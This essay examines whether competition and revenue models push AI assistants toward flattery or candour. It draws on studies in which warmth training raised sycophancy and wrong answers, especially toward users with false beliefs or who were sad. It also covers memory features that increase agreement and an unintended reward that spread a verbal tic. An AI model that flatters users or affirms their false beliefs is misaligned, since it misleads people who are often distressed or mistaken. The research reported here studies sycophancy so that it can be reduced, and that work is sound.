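In OpenAI's sample replies, the personalities mostly give the same advice. When a user has waited an hour for a reply to a message and asks "Am I overthinking this?", Friendly and Candid both begin with "Probably". Asked whether someone could teach a raccoon to use a tennis racket, Candid answers "not really", while Friendly answers "You could try" and warns about claw marks. None of the samples involves a user with a mistaken belief or a budget that doesn't add up, so they show little about candour. The coffee-van owner would have to submit her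 plan under both settings to find out whether only one would advise her to keep her job.

The warmth control may also change more than tone. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* says that turning warmth down leaves an answer just as long and complete. But in its example about job interviews, the warmer reply adds "You've got this" and omits the cooler reply's advice to research the company and confirm the logistics.

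OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the Nerdy personality, which the company retired in March 2026, accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses. This fits the earlier point that most people never change a default, though the figure is a share of responses, not of users, and the Candid or Friendly personalities may be more popular.

The figure comes from an investigation into why ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins. OpenAI had unintentionally rewarded metaphors about such creatures while training the Nerdy personality, which produced 66.7% of all goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. But during training, goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy instructions as in answers written with them. A provider that rewarded extra agreement only under a friendly setting could likewise unintentionally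 make its default more agreeable, although a verbal tic may spread more easily than a tendency to agree.

Microsoft tried a more openly critical conversation style, Real Talk, in its Copilot assistant. Its *Human-centered AI* (2025) introduced the style as one that "challenges assumptions with care". Microsoft had withdrawn it by early March 2026, calling it an experiment and promising to build the lessons into Copilot as a whole, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft drops Copilot's Real Talk* (2026). In *Request to Restore Real Talk Mode in Copilot* (2026), a user posting as Round Cat Rawlins asked Microsoft to restore it, saying it had pushed back and exposed flaws in reasoning in ways that ordinary Copilot couldn't.

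The disappearance of Copilot's critical mode seems to be evidence that competition rewards agreeableness. It would instead suggest that competition rewards candour if Copilot's default became more critical as a result, but Microsoft's statement included no measurements of that and no usage figures.

### What a friendly manner does to the facts

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, the paper on warmth mentioned at the start, has since appeared in Nature and bears directly on what a friendly setting might do. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 assistant replies in a warmer style while preserving their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then asked the models factual and medical questions and tested whether they would promote conspiracy theories.

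| What the user's message contained | Increase in wrong answers after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 points |
| The question and a false belief | 11 points |
| The question, a false belief and an emotional cue | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from separate analyses, so the small differences among the last three rows mean little. The gap between those rows and the first matters more, because people who confide in an assistant are often upset, mistaken or both.

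When the team trained three of the models on cold versions of the same replies, the models stayed about as accurate as before or improved, so training in general did not cause the warm models' loss of accuracy. A provider that relied on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics could easily miss this loss, because the warm models did about as well on them as the originals, except for the smallest model, which did worse on knowledge.

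How much of this applies to a "friendly" setting depends on how the provider builds it. OpenAI ran Nerdy with a system prompt (standing written instructions) and also trained its models to follow that prompt. When Ibrahim and colleagues gave three models warm instructions without extra training, accuracy fell less, and less consistently, than with training. It still dropped by as much as 14 points when the user had stated a false belief. The models date from 2024, and the team doesn't claim that every method of adding warmth has this effect.

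Models also respond differently to the same kind of instruction. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) had models play characters who were more or less agreeable. In some models the agreeable characters were much more sycophantic, while in others they were equally or less sycophantic. A friendly setting may therefore mislead users of one company's assistant but not another's. The paper recommends adding an instruction to put accuracy first.

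### Memory adds agreement without asking

Memory can change an assistant's answers even when the user hasn't chosen a personality. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, researchers at MIT and Penn State had 38 students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal disputes, with and without information from a student's conversations, and measured how often the models avoided finding the user at fault.

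Adding a short memory profile of the student raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout's agreement rose by 25% when it had the conversations themselves, but didn't change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1's agreement didn't change significantly with either.

Some of the increase in agreeableness is unrelated to the user's tastes. Llama 4 Scout also became 15% more agreeable, and Gemini 9%, after an artificial conversation that contained nothing about the student. Shomik Jain, the lead author, suggests in MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* that the length of a conversation may sometimes matter more than its content. In political explanations, however, the models tested reflected a student's politics more strongly only if they could infer those politics, which happened for 45% of students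 with Claude and 71% with GPT-4.1 Mini.

In this study, memory mostly made models more agreeable on average. If it were adjusting candour to each user's taste, it would make an assistant more critical for people who like criticism and more agreeable for people who don't. A few of the 38 students could still have received more criticism despite the average, and anyone can store a request for bluntness in an assistant's memory. GPT-5.1's result also suggests that a provider can offer memory without the extra agreement.

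### Companion apps

Ibrahim and colleagues note that Replika and Character.AI design their models for friendship and romance, so these companies are the obvious place to look for customers who pay for validation. The researchers expect many developers of companion apps to use warmth training similar to the kind they tested. If so, customers of those apps would get warmer but less accurate answers, and they would be especially likely to send the sad and confiding messages that made the errors worse.

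The claim that the market has split is an inference from how companion apps are built. A companion app can be affectionate and still tell a user to apologise to his sister. To show a split, a tester would have to give Replika and ChatGPT the same quarrels and false beliefs and find that Replika deferred to the user more often.

People who want validation also get it from general assistants. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's main ChatGPT forum in the second half of 2025. About 10% of the discussion expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour, and 9.5% expressed serious concerns. Those who valued it included people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation, and some credited ChatGPT's validation with saving their lives.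 Others worried about becoming dependent on it.

The percentages are rough because the team estimated them by searching for words associated with each theme. But they suggest that ChatGPT already serves both people who want comfort and people who can't stand flattery, often with the same settings.

### Programmers and employers

Coding customers are the most likely to push a provider toward candour, since they can run the code and a mistake may cost them money. The instructions for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are consistent with such pressure. A copy on a developer's blog, *Claude Code System Prompt*, has a section headed "Professional objectivity" that tells the model to "prioritize technical accuracy and truthfulness over validating the user's beliefs", to avoid unnecessary praise and to disagree when necessary. Anthropic didn't publish these instructions, but *Claude Code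 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) explains that parts of them are visible while the program runs.

The instructions show what Anthropic wants from its coding product, but not whether customers asked for it or how well the model complies. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude shouldn't flatter consumers either, so the coding and consumer products may differ little in candour. Businesses kept access to GPT-4o for longer than consumers did, though they may have needed time to switch.

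Anthropic has also reduced sycophancy in conversations about relationships, where business demand is a poor explanation because few employers are paying for the advice. People asking about a marriage can also rarely check what they are told. The study of personal guidance that Willison quoted, which drew on a million conversations, found high rates of sycophancy when people asked about relationships. Anthropic prepared new training data on guidance, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic in these conversations half as often as Opus 4.6.

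The evidence on human advisers didn't show whether habits learned on one kind of question carry over to another. In Opus 4.7 candour did carry over, since the model improved on other kinds of guidance too, much as mentions of goblins spread beyond the Nerdy personality. A provider would therefore find it hard to train one model to be strict with programmers and soft with everybody else. It would be easier to write separate instructions for each product.

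### Advertisers and subscribers

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. Free users could avoid them by upgrading to Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer messages a day. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. That is about 2.5% of the $40 billion a year implied by OpenAI's third-quarter revenue. Anthropic has kept Claude free of advertising.

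Ji and colleagues model one company that offers several plans, each with its own quality, amount of advertising and price. Users differ in how much they value quality, from θ = 0 to θ = 1, and the company can't tell them apart. If it improves a cheap plan, some people on expensive plans will switch down. The company therefore judges whether a user is worth serving by an adjusted value:

v(θ) = θ − (1 − F(θ)) / f(θ)

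F(θ) is the share of users who value quality at θ or less, and f(θ) is the density of users at θ. Without advertising, the company provides a useful service only where v is positive. If users are spread evenly, v(θ) = 2θ − 1, so the bottom half get no useful service. Advertising can make it profitable to serve some of them. But plans with a moderate amount of advertising get worse, so the company can charge top subscribers more for the same service because their alternative is poorer.

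"Quality" in this model means capability, such as a stronger AI model or more time spent reasoning. Nothing in the analysis depends on whether an answer agrees with the user. The same logic could lead a company to reserve candour for expensive plans if people would pay for it, even though candour costs almost nothing to supply. The company could charge for flattery instead if people would pay for that.

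Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, look at the choice question by question. An answer with an advertisement earns R if the user reads it, which happens with probability a. An answer without one earns nothing immediately but makes the user more likely to return and eventually subscribe. The provider should include the advertisement when

a · R > β (W_free − W_ad)

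W_free and W_ad are the future revenue the provider can expect after an answer without advertising and after one with it, and β discounts that revenue because it comes later. Suppose 80% of users read the answer and the advertisement then earns 3 cents, so the left side is 2.4 cents. The provider should show the advertisement if omitting it is worth 2 cents in future revenue. Competition favours answers without advertising because rivals make users quicker to leave, which could raise the value of omitting it to 3 cents, more than the advertisement earns.

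The result that competition gets rid of advertising depends on advertisements driving people away, so it doesn't necessarily apply to flattery. Many users enjoy being agreed with, and often they don't notice it. If flattery brings people back, a flattering answer raises future revenue, and competition pushes the provider to flatter more.

The source of revenue could still affect candour indirectly. A provider funded by advertising has more reason to keep people talking, because longer conversations leave room for more advertisements, while under a flat subscription they only add to computing costs. However, both kinds of provider need users to come back. Advertising could also bias answers toward the advertiser's product, which is a different problem from bias toward the user's opinion. OpenAI says advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers.

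Advertising might even make some people's answers less agreeable. Ji and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 American users in which 27% said advertising would make them less willing to use personalisation. If they turned memory off, they would lose some of the agreement that comes with it. Avoiding advertising may not be enough to produce candour, since Claude, which avoids it, leaned toward the user like every other model in the survey of 102.

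### How people cope with flattery they don't want

About 8% of the Reddit discussion that Noshin and colleagues analysed was about custom prompts or instructions to reduce sycophancy. One user told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning and gently correct factual errors. Others worded their questions to avoid revealing what they suspected. One person suggested asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, instead of writing that bananas made them feel unwell and asking about allergies.

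Some people skipped over the compliments. Some stopped talking to AI about their feelings and used it only for practical tasks. Others moved to a rival. One of them, the user who had asked for gentle corrections, reported switching to Grok and being impressed when it called an offensive joke rude. Its response to one such joke is a weak test of candour, and xAI's own figures for Grok 4.1 suggest that this user may not have found what they were looking for.

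Leaving is the only one of these responses that costs the provider a subscription. A woman who writes her own instructions, ignores the praise or stops asking about her marriage still pays $20 a month, and may look like a satisfied customer. If she has written her own instructions, a candid rival is also less attractive to her, because she already gets some of the candour it would offer.

Written instructions can change more than an assistant's tone, as Naveed and Fain showed with an objective assistant. People who discussed policy with it were more likely than those who used the ordinary version to become less confident in their opinions, but no more likely to change them. However, few people write instructions as carefully as researchers do, and some Reddit users felt that customising ChatGPT made it less intelligent.

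### Different people or different occasions

The same person may want harsh criticism of her code in the morning and comfort after a quarrel in the evening. If most people are like this, the market is segmented by occasion, and giving each customer either a candid or an agreeable product won't satisfy them.

A provider can find out whether each user always wants the same degree of candour or wants different degrees on different occasions by following individuals, but not by looking at averages. Suppose users want candour on 70% of questions overall. If each user's preference is fixed, someone who wanted candour once will want it next time. If it depends on the occasion, the chance is still 70%, and an assistant that is always candid will disappoint every user on three questions out of ten.

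ChatGPT's personalities suit users whose preferences stay the same better than users whose preferences vary by occasion, because a change applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones. Still, code and emails follow the needs of the task instead of the chosen personality, and users can override it with instructions during a conversation. One Reddit user set up a code word that switched ChatGPT into a mode with more initiative and follow-up questions.

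Claude's candour already varies by topic. In the figures Willison quoted, it was sycophantic most often about spirituality and relationships. The people who raise these topics may differ from those who raise others, so the figures don't prove that the same person gets different treatment. Anthropic evidently didn't regard the extra agreement about relationships as a service to some customers, since it trained the next model to do less of it.

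Someone who wants comfort after a quarrel doesn't necessarily want to be told they were right. An assistant that was both kind and honest could serve the same person when they want comfort and when they want candour, without making them choose between settings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they consider it an open question whether this would preserve both qualities.
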